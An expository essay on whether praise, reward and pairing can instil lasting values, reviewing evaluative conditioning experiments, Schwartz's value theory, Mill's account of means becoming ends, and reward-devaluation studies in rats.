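# Whether values can be instilled by conditioning, and how stable values are

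## What a value is and what conditioning does

Conditioning is learning by association. A person or an animal comes to expect one event after another, or repeats an act because of what followed it last time, without needing the connection explained. Psychologists have studied it for over a century, often with animals and with small things such as a tone, a lever or a pellet of food. A value is a much larger thing, something that a person or other agent cares about for its own sake and across many situations, such as honesty or tradition. Parents, teachers and governments have often used praise, payment and punishment as though conditioning could produce values. Whether they were right depends partly on experimental evidence and partly on philosophical questions about what counts as having a value and what it would mean for a value to be stable.

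In a hypothetical case, parents praise their four-year-old daughter, Anna, every time she lets another child play with her toys, and she begins to share more. At thirty-five she gives money away without telling anyone, so nobody will praise her for it, and she feels ashamed when she has been stingy. Did the praise she received as a child make her value generosity?

For that to be true, the praise must have mattered to her at four, or it could not have changed what she did. It must also have changed more than whether she handed over toys, since as an adult she is generous with money, time and credit for other people's work, none of which her parents praised. She must have come to want to be generous even when it leads to nothing else. And she must be more generous than she would have been without the praise, which is the hardest condition to check because other things could explain her generosity.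 Her parents may be generous people whom she copied, or they may have passed on a warm temperament with their genes. She may also have thought the matter over at nineteen and decided that generosity was right.

### Values, attitudes, desires and habits

Some of Anna's giving could come from things other than values. One is an attitude, or liking, which is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) mentions both a mosquito in the night and communism as things people can have attitudes towards, so an evaluation of something abstract is not necessarily a value. On the paper's account, values differ from attitudes because they apply across situations and matter more to a person's idea of who she is. Anna may like one charity because its founder is charming, and she could stop liking it without becoming less generous.

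A desire is for a particular outcome and usually ends when the person gets it, whereas a value has no outcome that completes it. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, credits this point to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who observed that nobody tries to "reach" fairness; it guides people as they choose among things they can reach. A habit is an act that a familiar setting triggers whether or not the person still cares about the result. If Anna drops her change into the charity tin by the till out of habit, she may go on doing it after the tin starts collecting for a cause she dislikes.

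We can't always tell these apart from behavior alone. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and gets the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, even though they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

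For Anna, the most important distinction is between ends and means. A person wants an end for itself and a means only for what it leads to. The same thing can be both. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, gives the example of running, which someone may enjoy and also do for their health. He avoids the word "goal" because it blurs this distinction. A laboratory volunteer who follows an instruction to read words and ignore their colours has a goal, but may attach no worth to reading the words. Perhaps she wants to feel capable or to impress the experimenter. Similarly, Anna at four could have sharing as her goal and her parents' approval as her end.

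### Schwartz's basic values

The most widely used account of values in psychology comes from Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He treats them as beliefs closely tied to emotion and says each person ranks them by importance. He sorts them into ten types, including benevolence (concern for the welfare of people one sees often), universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature) and conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations).

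Benevolence and conformity can produce the same behaviour, but Schwartz separates them by motive. Benevolence gives a person an internal reason to cooperate, while conformity leads her to cooperate to avoid bad outcomes for herself. Anna at thirty-five resembles the first case, and Anna at four may have resembled the second. Praise that taught her only to stay in other people's favour would have instilled conformity, which is also a value, rather than the benevolence her parents intended.

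Schwartz arranges the ten types in a circle, with similar motives side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Achievement is opposite benevolence, for example, because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. He reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. The number of types is less settled than the circular structure. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) compares the circle to the continuum of colours, where any division is partly a choice, and divides it into nineteen values instead.

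This research has two limits that matter for Anna. First, Schwartz's definition does not by itself require that a person want the thing as an end, and his predecessor Milton Rokeach even had a class of "instrumental values" that included politeness and courage. Second, researchers mostly find out what people value by asking them. In 2021, Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the path from values through attitudes to behaviour by measuring actual behaviour rather than people's own reports of it. A questionnaire can establish that Anna calls generosity important, but researchers would need another method to find out what she does with her money when she is alone.

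### Conditioning and reward

Noba's *Conditioning and Learning* separates the two basic forms of conditioning by what the learner connects. In classical conditioning, the learner connects one event with another that matters. For example, a child who often gets an ice cream after hearing a van's tune will eventually salivate at the tune alone, even though the child did nothing to cause it. In operant conditioning, the learner connects her own behaviour with its consequences. People repeat acts that bring rewards and avoid acts that bring unwanted results, according to Macmillan's *7.1 Basic Learning Concepts and Classical Conditioning*. Anna's case is operant because she shares more often as a result of being praised for it.

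In a real household, both basic forms of conditioning happen at once. The parents' warmth follows Anna's act, but it also accompanies the other child's smile and the word "generous". If she comes to like the smile more because it was paired with that warmth, psychologists call this evaluative conditioning. If she will then work to bring about the smile, it has become a conditioned reinforcer. Neither basic form clearly instills a value, since one makes a response follow a cue and the other makes an act more or less frequent, and Anna's generosity at thirty-five is not a single response or act.

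A reward is an outcome or internal signal that strengthens whatever led to it. Praise is therefore a reward for Anna only if she shares more after receiving it, whatever her parents intended. Theories of decision-making also use a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is in itself. In Rigoli's example, someone believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The reward function assigns 10 to the chocolate and 0 to the fridge. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to this person, but only as a means to the chocolate.

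In reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent learns to collect reward, "value" has a different meaning from the everyday one. It is the reward an agent can expect from a situation onwards. Sotala explains that a situation has high value in this sense if one can reliably get from it to situations with high reward. Standing at an open fridge would therefore have high value, but people don't hold it as a value in the way they hold honesty. A high expected reward shows only that something is a good means of getting reward.

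In these terms, the question about Anna is whether sharing acquired a number of its own or stayed at zero and was worth doing only for the praise. Rigoli distinguishes innate incentives, which are outcomes that evolution made desirable or undesirable, from acquired incentives, which start neutral and become desirable or undesirable through learning. Sharing may not be purely acquired. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children in every culture investigated help others spontaneously and seek bonding and collaboration with adults, so Anna's parents may have raised a number that was already above zero.

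Even the value of food depends partly on learning, and the learned value that guides a choice can be out of date. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some of them eat their fill. As long as the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it delivered food again, they stopped after a few trials. They had eaten this food only when hungry, so they acted as if it were still worth as much until they tasted it on a full stomach.

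### Wanting, liking and valence

Wanting a thing and enjoying it usually go together, but laboratory experiments have separated them. Researchers in this field call the enjoyment "liking", a narrower sense than in attitude research, where the word means favourable evaluation. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions. In the 1980s, most researchers thought this chemical messenger was the source of pleasure. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment.

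Wanting can also occur without liking. Robinson and Berridge report a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak to feel, and the users said both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts 'wanting' in quotation marks to distinguish this kind of pull from ordinary desire, in which a person has some idea of what she wants.

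It is not obvious whether a theory of values should be based on wanting or liking. Rigoli ties the reward function to wanting, arguing that wanting is what affects motivation and choice. Sotala gives priority to liking because wants without any liking seem to him closer to unwelcome compulsions, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. If Anna could not stop giving but got no satisfaction from it, Rigoli and Sotala would have to disagree about whether she valued giving.

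Valence is the goodness or badness that a thought carries for the person thinking it, which inclines her to pursue the thought or drop it. The blog post *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* gives the example of thinking about opening a window. If the thought has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person may get up and open the window; if it has negative valence, she drops it. Valence doesn't have to come with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. In a study that Berridge describes, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it; after angry faces, they poured and drank less and would pay less. Their ratings of their own mood did not change.

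Philosophers disagree about what valence is. *On Valence* (2023) compares the view that it is a kind of command (more of this, less of that) with the view that it represents how good or bad something is for the creature, and favors the second. If that is correct, a thought can carry the wrong valence. For example, Anna's thought of giving might feel good to her because of the praise, regardless of what giving is actually worth.

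### Three meanings of "stable"

Calling a value stable can mean at least three things. One is persistence, as when Anna cares about generosity at twenty and still does at fifty. Panel studies measure persistence by questioning the same people years apart. Another is consistency across situations, as when she is generous at work as well as at home. A third is endorsement, which means that on reflection she approves of being generous and would resist changing.

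A learned preference can last for years without being consistent across settings. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, considers a token that predicts food inside an experimental chamber and nowhere else. An animal might work for such tokens for years and ignore them outside. Rigoli contrasts this with an ultimate value, which governs conduct in every setting, and illustrates it with invented figures for Alexander the Great. In the palace, drinking has a 0.6 chance of bringing reward and urging the nobles to war only 0.4. Alexander urges the nobles anyway, because conquest does best across all the settings of his life. This makes him consistent across settings, but it doesn't settle whether he will still care about conquest ten years later.

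Consistency is also hard to judge. Steinert explains that in Schwartz's theory a value matters in every situation that has implications for it, but more in some than in others. People also differ over which situations involve a given value. Hanel and colleagues report that when researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for situations in which equality is relevant, some thought of treating all one's children alike and others thought of equal pay for men and women. If Anna tips well but never lends her car, she may be inconsistent, or she may not think of lending as generosity.

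A desire can persist even when the person who has it does not endorse it, as addiction shows. According to Robinson and Berridge, urges to take a drug can continue for months or years after a person has stopped, often despite a sincere wish to be rid of them. Sotala cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's case of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. People can also endorse a value that does not last. A student may sincerely swear that she will never give up her politics, yet give them up by thirty. Steinert notes that people usually perceive their own values as fixed even though studies find that values change. Sincere conviction is therefore poor evidence that a value will persist. A person may also rank a value highly without being ready to defend it. Hanel and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who had first read and rated reasons for and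 against the importance of equality held on to it better when an essay attacked it.

So each kind of stability needs its own evidence. Thirty years of identical questionnaire answers would not show that Anna is generous in every part of her life, or that she would refuse a pill that made her selfish.

Views about where values come from range between two extremes. One, usually associated with the American behaviourists John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner, is that values are wholly the product of conditioning, so a person with a different history of rewards and punishments would have different values. The other is that nature or early life fixes them. Some versions of this view appeal to genes. Another, which Schwartz attributes to the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, is that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards.

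## How pairing a thing with something liked changes how it is judged

If conditioning produces values, it must at some point make a person like something she was indifferent to. Evaluative conditioning is the simplest example. Experimenters show people something neutral together with something they already like or dislike, and their liking for the neutral thing increases or decreases accordingly.

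### Two experiments

Hughes, Mattavelli and De Houwer (2018), in *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning*, recruited 135 people online and showed them four words they had probably never seen: Morag, Cacht, Ailbe and Struan. On each of 48 trials, two grey rectangles slid across the screen and disappeared, uncovering a word behind one and a picture behind the other. Two of the words always appeared with pleasant pictures, such as a dog, a lake or a rainbow, and the other two with unpleasant ones, such as a bloody knife or a garbage dump. Participants then rated each word on scales from −5 to +5, such as one from "I don't like it" to "I like it".

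When the word and the picture ended up side by side, participants rated the word that came with pleasant pictures almost six points higher than the word that came with unpleasant ones. When they ended up on opposite sides of the screen, the gap was about three points. The difference in ratings can't be due to "Morag" sounding nicer than "Cacht", because the experimenters varied which words went with which kind of picture from one participant to the next.

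This design compares one word with another but doesn't track how liking for a word changes. Uram and Balas (2026) measured changes in liking in *Shaping attitudes toward body-related cues via evaluative conditioning*. Their 146 participants rated eight geometric figures from −10 to +10, saw each figure eight times beside a photograph of a person, then rated the figures again. Four figures always appeared with people of average weight, whom the participants had rated favourably, and the other four with obese people, whom they had rated unfavourably.

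Liking for the figures shown with average-weight people rose from −0.05 to 0.88. Liking for the other figures fell from 0.02 to −0.40, a change small enough to be due to chance. Seeing a figure several times may in itself make people like it more, so the important comparison is between the two sets, which participants saw equally often. Liking for the first set rose by about 1.35 points relative to the second. Participants' liking for the two kinds of photograph differed by more than eight points, so roughly a sixth of that difference carried over to the figures.

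### How large the effect is

The standard estimate of the effect comes from Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, who combined 214 studies. They found a mean effect of d = 0.52, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.582. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

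d = (average with pairing − average in the comparison condition) / standard deviation

Suppose one group rates a word after seeing it with pleasant pictures and another group rates it without them. If the ratings are normally distributed, a d of 0.52 means that about 70 per cent of the first group rate the word above the second group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the pictures had no effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the pictures would give the higher rating about 64 per cent of the time. The effect is therefore easy to detect in a group, but it doesn't reliably predict how any one person will feel.

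Hofmann and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of the variation in results between studies reflects real differences rather than sampling error. The average effect of 0.52 therefore covers some procedures that work well and others that hardly work.

Some of the variation has known sources. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger effects when people were more aware of which things went together, and when the liked or disliked item stayed visible long enough for them to see it consciously. They found weaker effects after extinction, in which the neutral thing appears repeatedly on its own. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite a 1992 experiment in which the effect grew with each pairing until it levelled off after about twenty.

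The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure liking. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects when people reported their liking than with implicit measures, where researchers infer liking from something like the speed of a response. Hughes and colleagues used both kinds of measure. In their speeded test, participants sorted words with two keys, and a participant who likes "Morag" should be faster when "Morag" and "good" share a key. Participants showed a small preference (d = 0.25) for words that had appeared close to pleasant pictures, but no preference distinguishable from zero for words that had appeared far from their pictures. Self-reports may show larger effects partly because participants who have guessed the purpose of an experiment can give the ratings they think the experimenter wants, which is harder to do in a speeded test.

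Few psychologists doubt that pairing changes liking. In *Associative learning of likes and dislikes*, De Houwer, Thomas and Baeyens (2001) found significant effects across many kinds of materials and procedures. But psychologists disagree about what a person learns from the pairing.

### An automatic link or a belief

On one view, people can link two things just by seeing them together, without drawing any conclusion. Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) write that attitudes can develop through the "mere co-occurrence" of an object with things a person likes or dislikes. They propose that this happens by misattribution. For example, someone sees an unfamiliar cartoon character beside a puppy, feels mild pleasure because of the puppy, and mistakes it for a reaction to the character. The effect should be stronger when the source of the feeling is easier to confuse.

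Jan De Houwer and others argue instead that people form a belief about how the two things are related. Hughes and colleagues set out a version of this view in which a pairing works like a symbol. Without other information, people take it to mean that the two things are similar, much as if someone had told them "A is similar to B". They come to like Morag because they treat it as the same sort of thing as a rainbow.

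The two views make different predictions when the things shown together are not similar. For example, a picture of a medicine might always appear beside a picture of a sick child. If a link forms automatically, people should come to dislike the medicine. If people form a belief instead, those who think the medicine causes the illness should dislike it, and those who think it prevents the illness should like it. The belief view also implies that telling people which things are paired would change their liking even if they never saw the pictures.

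Hughes and colleagues say that what a pairing conveys should depend on, among other things, instructions and verbal descriptions of how the two things are related. Evidence that it does can't settle the dispute alone, because someone who believes in automatic links can accept that people also learn from what they are told. But telling people that two things are opposed does not always cancel the effect of seeing them together. Their evaluation of one may still shift towards their evaluation of the other, which an automatic link would explain more easily than a belief would.

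Hughes and colleagues designed their sliding rectangles to test the belief view. If closeness on the screen suggests similarity, words that end up near a picture should take on more of its value, and they did in ratings. But misattribution predicts the same result, because people more easily confuse the source of a feeling when two things are side by side. Jones, Olson and Fazio had themselves recommended placing the items close together.

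Four further experiments tested a more distinctive prediction. The researchers kept the important pairs at a medium distance and varied the distance between other pairs, so that the same gap would look small to some participants and large to others. If people read distance as a sign of similarity, this should have changed how much they liked the words. The researchers found no evidence that it did and concluded that their results did not strongly support their theory.

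### Whether people have to notice the pairing

A better test is whether pairing changes the judgments of people who don't notice that the two things go together. A link might still form in them, but it is hard to see how they could form a belief about a relation they haven't noticed.

Some experimenters have tried to prevent people from noticing the pairing by showing the items very briefly, suppressing them from conscious vision, placing them away from the centre of gaze or giving participants a demanding second task. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) review this work in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* and report that experimenters have largely failed to find any change in liking.

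The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants play a security guard who watches a stream of images and words and presses a key whenever a target appears. Among the items that aren't targets, one Pokémon character always appears with pleasant words or images and another with unpleasant ones. Olson and Fazio found that participants preferred the first character, including those who could not report the pairings afterwards.

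In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in twelve laboratories, including Olson's. Olson and Fazio approved the design. Each of the two characters appeared twenty times, each time with a different word or image. Participants then filled in unrelated questionnaires and made quick choices between pairs of characters, which gave each participant a preference score from −10 to +10. The experimenters waited until after the choices to ask what participants had noticed.

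The result depended on whom the researchers counted as aware. Olson and Fazio's original rule was lenient, since it counted people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings in answer to open questions. Moran and colleagues used that rule and three others, with these results:

| Who counted as aware | People left in the unaware group | Effect in the unaware group (95% interval) | Effect in the aware group |
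|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who described both pairings correctly | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.30 |
| Anyone who mentioned any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.33 |
| Anyone who, when asked directly, said that one character always came with pleasant items and another with unpleasant ones | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) | 0.24 |
| Anyone who said this and also matched each character correctly, without merely guessing | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.37 |

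The effects are in Hedges's g, which is similar to d. Unaware participants show a small effect of 0.12 under the original rule, but their effect cannot be distinguished from zero under the other three. If preference scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.12 means that about 55 per cent of people would lean towards the character paired with pleasant items, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

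Olson and Fazio, whose reply appears in the same paper, called this an "unqualified replication". They noted that the effect was in the predicted direction in eleven of the twelve samples under their own rule, and in at least nine under each of the others. They also argued that the stricter rules can remove people who were unaware, because someone who has come to like a character without knowing why may guess from her liking that it appeared with pleasant things. Moran and colleagues found no significant difference between the four results, so they could not conclude that the choice of rule mattered.

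The statistical point is fair, but there are good reasons to doubt the original claim. Moran and colleagues calculated that the 2001 study had only about a 13 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.12. When they combined the 23 earlier studies that used the task, the average effect was 0.20. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

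Kurdi and six colleagues, all of whom had worked on the replication, then reanalysed its data. They objected that the original rule counted people as unaware if they had noticed only one of the two pairings, or had noticed both but mixed up the characters. When they separated these partly aware people from the fully unaware, they found that the apparent effect among the unaware came from the partly aware. They also checked whether the four rules agreed with one another. For instance, anyone who can describe the pairings unprompted should also say yes when asked about them directly. The rules were quite unreliable by this standard.

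A deeper problem with asking people afterwards is that they can notice a pairing and then forget it. In *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) therefore tested the narrower question of whether liking changes when people feel they don't remember the pairing. For each item, participants who felt they remembered pressed one of two buttons to report whether it had appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. Those who didn't remember used a separate pair of buttons to say whether they found the item itself pleasant or unpleasant, so nobody had to guess. Across three experiments, the researchers found no support for a change in liking without a feeling of remembering.

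Stahl and colleagues note that earlier work did find a small effect without conscious memory. That work used a different method, which estimates memory and attitude from the pattern of answers across whole groups. Stahl and colleagues also found that people's liking for an item could influence their memory of what it had appeared with, and not only when they were unsure. So a person who says she remembers the pairing may partly be reporting how she feels about the item.

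Overall, the evidence gives little support to the idea that people pick up likings from pairings they never notice. This favours the belief view but does not establish it. Bar-Anan and Balas describe that view as a family of models, none of which explains in detail why seeing two things together should change liking. If Anna believes that a smile tends to come with praise, it does not follow that the smile is good. Someone who believes in automatic links could also say that a link needs attention to form, but then forms automatically. And people may store neither a link nor a belief about similarity, but remember the pairings and consult those memories when asked what they like.

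More than one of these processes may produce the effect. De Houwer (2007) argued in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning* that the conditions for the effect depend on which process produces it in a given case. This could explain why the results conflict. He urged researchers to ask when awareness is necessary instead of whether it always is.

Much of this matters less for Anna, since a four-year-old whose parents praise her out loud will almost certainly notice the praise. It matters more for the claim that people absorb values from advertising, the company they keep or their parents' tone of voice without any chance to object. If they have to notice a pairing before it affects them, they have at least some chance to ask whether it gives them a reason to like anything. The mechanism also affects what could undo the learning. If Anna likes sharing because she believes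 that people who share are well regarded, finding out that this is false might make her like it less, whereas an automatic link could survive the discovery.

### From liking a picture to holding a value

These experiments produced attitudes, such as liking the word "Morag", but not values. The participants had no occasion to act on that liking in other parts of their lives, and nothing suggests that they came to care about the word.

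The experiments also relied on things the participants already liked or disliked. In the surveillance task, the pleasant words included "worthwhile", "beneficial" and "commendable", which people use to praise what they value. Pairing transferred some of the liking for these words to a cartoon character. This transfer can be explained without explaining why anyone liked what the words stood for. The same process could explain how a politician gains from standing beside a flag, but only among people who already care about the flag. In Anna's case, pairing might explain how her liking for her parents' warmth spread to another child's smile, but her liking for warmth must have another source.

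Uram and Balas come closer to a socially important subject, because opinions about body weight affect how people treat one another and themselves. But they used photographs of bodies to change how participants felt about circles, squares and triangles, so the experiment does not show that pairing can alter what people think of bodies. Participants also did not come to see the figures shown with obese people as relatively wider or taller. The difference between the two sets of figures did not depend on participants' self-esteem or on how much they compared their bodies with other people's.

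Other researchers have tried to change what people think of their own bodies, which is a harder and more relevant test. Uram and Balas review this work. In early studies, women who were worried about their bodies saw photographs of themselves paired with smiling faces, and afterwards they reported being more satisfied with their bodies. Later and more rigorous studies did not confirm this. A direct replication with undergraduate women found no advantage over a placebo, and a randomised trial of several online sessions for adolescents with eating disorders found no specific improvement. Turning the task into a mobile game did not help, nor did replacing the smiles with Facebook "likes" and positive emojis.

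These failures suggest that a result obtained with invented words may not carry over to something a person has thought about for years, though they don't prove that pairing can never change something people care about. Someone who has never heard of Morag has no other information to weigh against a picture of a rainbow. A woman who dislikes her body may have many memories and opinions behind that dislike, and she knows that an experimenter chose the smiling faces. If pairing works through beliefs, a few smiles are weak evidence against all that. If it works through links, new ones may have to compete with many older ones. Either way, it would be easier to create a first impression by conditioning than to replace a settled evaluation.

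Using the names of values directly would not remove the difficulty. Suppose experimenters showed the word "tradition" beside pleasant pictures, and participants then rated the word more favourably. The participants might have come to like the word, the idea, or only the look of the word on the screen. A pleasantness rating would not show that they now valued tradition more. The experimenters would also need to find that participants ranked tradition higher against other values, that it affected what they did in situations unlike the experiment, and that they would give something up for it.

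It is also uncertain how much evaluative conditioning happens outside the laboratory. Moran, Nudler and Bar-Anan (2023) reviewed the field in *Evaluative Conditioning*. Among the most important open questions, they named how relevant the effect is to everyday life and how much control people have over it once they notice that two things occur together.

Laboratory conditions are unusually favourable to the effect. Experimenters choose something participants have no opinion about, show it with only one kind of picture and ask for a rating soon afterwards. Ordinary experience is rarely so consistent. When Anna shares a toy, her parents praise her and the other child smiles, but she also loses the toy for the afternoon, and the other child may break it. She may still come to like sharing, but we can't predict this from the laboratory results, because the participants did not have to give anything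 up.

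## How a means comes to be wanted for itself

The participants in the pairing experiments came to like a word or a shape, but they never had to work for it. Wanting something for itself takes more than liking it. Anna shared at four to get her parents' approval, and at thirty-five she gives money away even when she can't get approval for it. If conditioning explains this change, it must be able to turn a means into an end.

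### Mill on money and virtue

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people can come to want a thing for its own sake after first wanting it only as a means. He believed that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, but he accepted that people also want virtue, money, power and fame for their own sake. Money starts out no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it only for what it buys. Some come to associate it so strongly with those things that they want the money itself. Their desire to own it can keep growing even as they lose interest in anything they could spend it on.

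Mill thought that people come to love virtue in the same way. At first they want it only because it leads to pleasure and, especially, protects them from pain. He concluded that the way to strengthen a weak will to do right is to make the person associate doing right with pleasure, or doing wrong with pain. Anna's parents followed roughly this advice when they praised her. Mill added that someone who loves virtue for itself feels pain at not having more of it, which resembles Anna's shame when she has been stingy.

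Mill thought habit can lead people to go on willing what they no longer desire, and he used this to explain how a person of settled virtue may act without any thought of pleasure. So Anna's giving at thirty-five does not by itself show that generosity has become an end for her.

Mill still had to reconcile these desires with his claim that happiness is the only end. He said that people who want money or virtue for itself want it as "part of happiness". But he had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. G. E. Moore ridiculed the phrase in "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), by asking whether Mill thought that actual coins were in a person's mind as part of their pleasant feelings. He accused Mill of calling money only a means, then admitting that people want it for itself, and hiding the contradiction by treating a means to an end as part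 of the end.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had read Mill more charitably. He thought that Mill had written loosely and meant that money can become a source of pleasure. A miser enjoys simply knowing that he owns money, without any thought of spending it. This reading avoids treating coins as part of a state of mind, because the miser's pleasure is part of his happiness and the coins are only what he takes pleasure in. But it seems to make money a means again, this time to the pleasure of owning it.

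The best defense of Mill is that people can take pleasure in owning something without wanting it for the sake of the pleasure. The miser may enjoy owning money because he already cares about owning it. Mill went further and claimed that desiring a thing for itself and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. This is hard to maintain now that experimenters have separated wanting from enjoyment in rats and drug users. But his account of how a means becomes an end doesn't depend on that claim, because association could make people want money for itself whether or not happiness is the only thing they ultimately want.

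In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport called much the same idea "functional autonomy". He meant that an adult's motive can become independent of whatever first produced it. One of his examples was a former sailor who longs for the sea, although he may first have gone to sea only to earn a living. Allport's term names the result but not the process that produces it. The examples also have other possible explanations. A miser who never spends may be afraid of poverty, in which case he still wants money as a means to safety. To rule out such explanations, researchers need to know what the original reward was and be able to make it worthless.

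### How a cue gains value

Experimenters can do this with animals. They usually begin with classical conditioning, in which a light or a tone repeatedly comes before food. The best-known mathematical account of what the animal learns is the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the value of the cue on trial t, and R(t) is the reward that follows it. The prediction error, R(t) − V(t), is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the animal corrects on each trial.

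Suppose a light starts with a value of 0, the food is worth 10 and α is 0.2. On the first trial the prediction error is 10, so the value of the light rises by 0.2 × 10 = 2. On the second the error is only 8, so the value rises by 1.6. The first four trials go as follows:

| Trial | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.88 |
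| 4 | 4.88 | 5.12 | 5.90 |

After n trials the value is 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which is 8.93 after ten trials and 9.88 after twenty. It approaches 10 without reaching it, because the animal learns less as the food becomes less surprising. If the food followed the light only half the time, the value would settle around 5.

When several cues appear together, the full version of the rule compares the reward with the sum of their values. If the light is already worth 10 and the experimenters add a tone, the food produces no prediction error and the tone gains no value. Psychologists call this blocking. Similarly, if Anna's grandmother praises everything Anna does, Anna may learn little about sharing from the praise, because she expected it anyway.

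Under this rule, something can also gain value because an expected harm doesn't happen. Suppose an animal expects a shock worth −10, but a new signal appears and no shock comes. The prediction error is 0 − (−10) = 10, so the value of the signal rises from 0 to 2. Rigoli cites experiments in which animals preferred options that led to a signal of safety, although nobody has shown that they want the signal apart from the safety it predicts. He also describes pigeons that avoided a stimulus they had seen when no food came. By the same rule, a child whose parents were often angry might come to value sharing because it meant nobody would shout, even if nobody ever praised it.

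However, we can't tell from the rule whether the light has become an end. A value of 9.88 might represent how much food the animal expects after the light, or how much the animal now values the light for itself. Rigoli notes that most mathematical models of classical conditioning don't separate the two.

### Why spoiling the reward matters

In the standard experiment, rats first learn that a light comes before food. The experimenters then give them a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and the rats press it repeatedly. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer.

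This doesn't confirm Mill's account, because the rats may be pressing in the hope of food, just as people make an effort to get a train ticket without caring about tickets. To test the account, we need to know whether the rats would still press for the light if they no longer wanted the food.

Experimenters use a devaluation test to find out. After the rats have learned to associate the light with food, the experimenters make the food unattractive, often by giving it to the rats and then making them ill. They do this without showing the light, so the rats learn nothing new about it. Then they offer the lever. If the rats want the light only as a means to food, they should press less than rats that still like the food. If they want the light for itself, they should press about as much as those rats.

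In a devaluation test, Anna would have to stop caring what her parents thought of her, and we would then see whether she continued to give. Her secret giving is not such a test, because although her parents no longer praise her for it, she might still want their praise as much as ever.

Parkinson and colleagues ran such a test on rats in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (2005). In Rigoli's account, the rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever that was later introduced and produced the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

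In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) knew of no other experiment that had tested this, and they repeated the result with flavoured sugar pellets. One group of rats received an injection of lithium chloride straight after eating the pellets and stopped eating them after two or three sessions. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections on different days, so they still liked the pellets. The researchers then removed the food cup and gave the rats two levers or chains. One produced a one-second presentation of the cue that had come before the pellets, and the other produced a control cue.

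With both groups combined, the rats worked more for the cue that had come before the pellets (p = 0.043). The researchers found no sign that spoiling the pellets reduced this preference, but with only eleven rats they could easily have missed a moderate reduction. They found the same pattern in twelve more rats that were controls in an experiment on brain damage. The results are good evidence that rats will work for a cue after its reward has lost its appeal, but weaker evidence that they want the cue just as much as before.

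Burke and colleagues also found that rats will work for a cue that has gained almost no value of its own. They used blocking. First, one light came before banana pellets, for example, and another before grape pellets, which the rats liked equally well. Then the second light appeared with a new tone, and banana pellets followed. The second light already predicted equally good food, so the tone should have gained no general value. But the flavour was unexpected, so the rats could learn that the tone meant banana.

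Five rats worked as hard to hear this tone as to see a light with a full history of reward. In a related experiment that Burke and colleagues summarise, rats stopped working for a tone of this kind once the researchers devalued the food, apparently because they had wanted the tone only as a means to the food. So a rat may press a lever for a cue because it wants the cue, the food, or both, and its pressing looks the same in each case.

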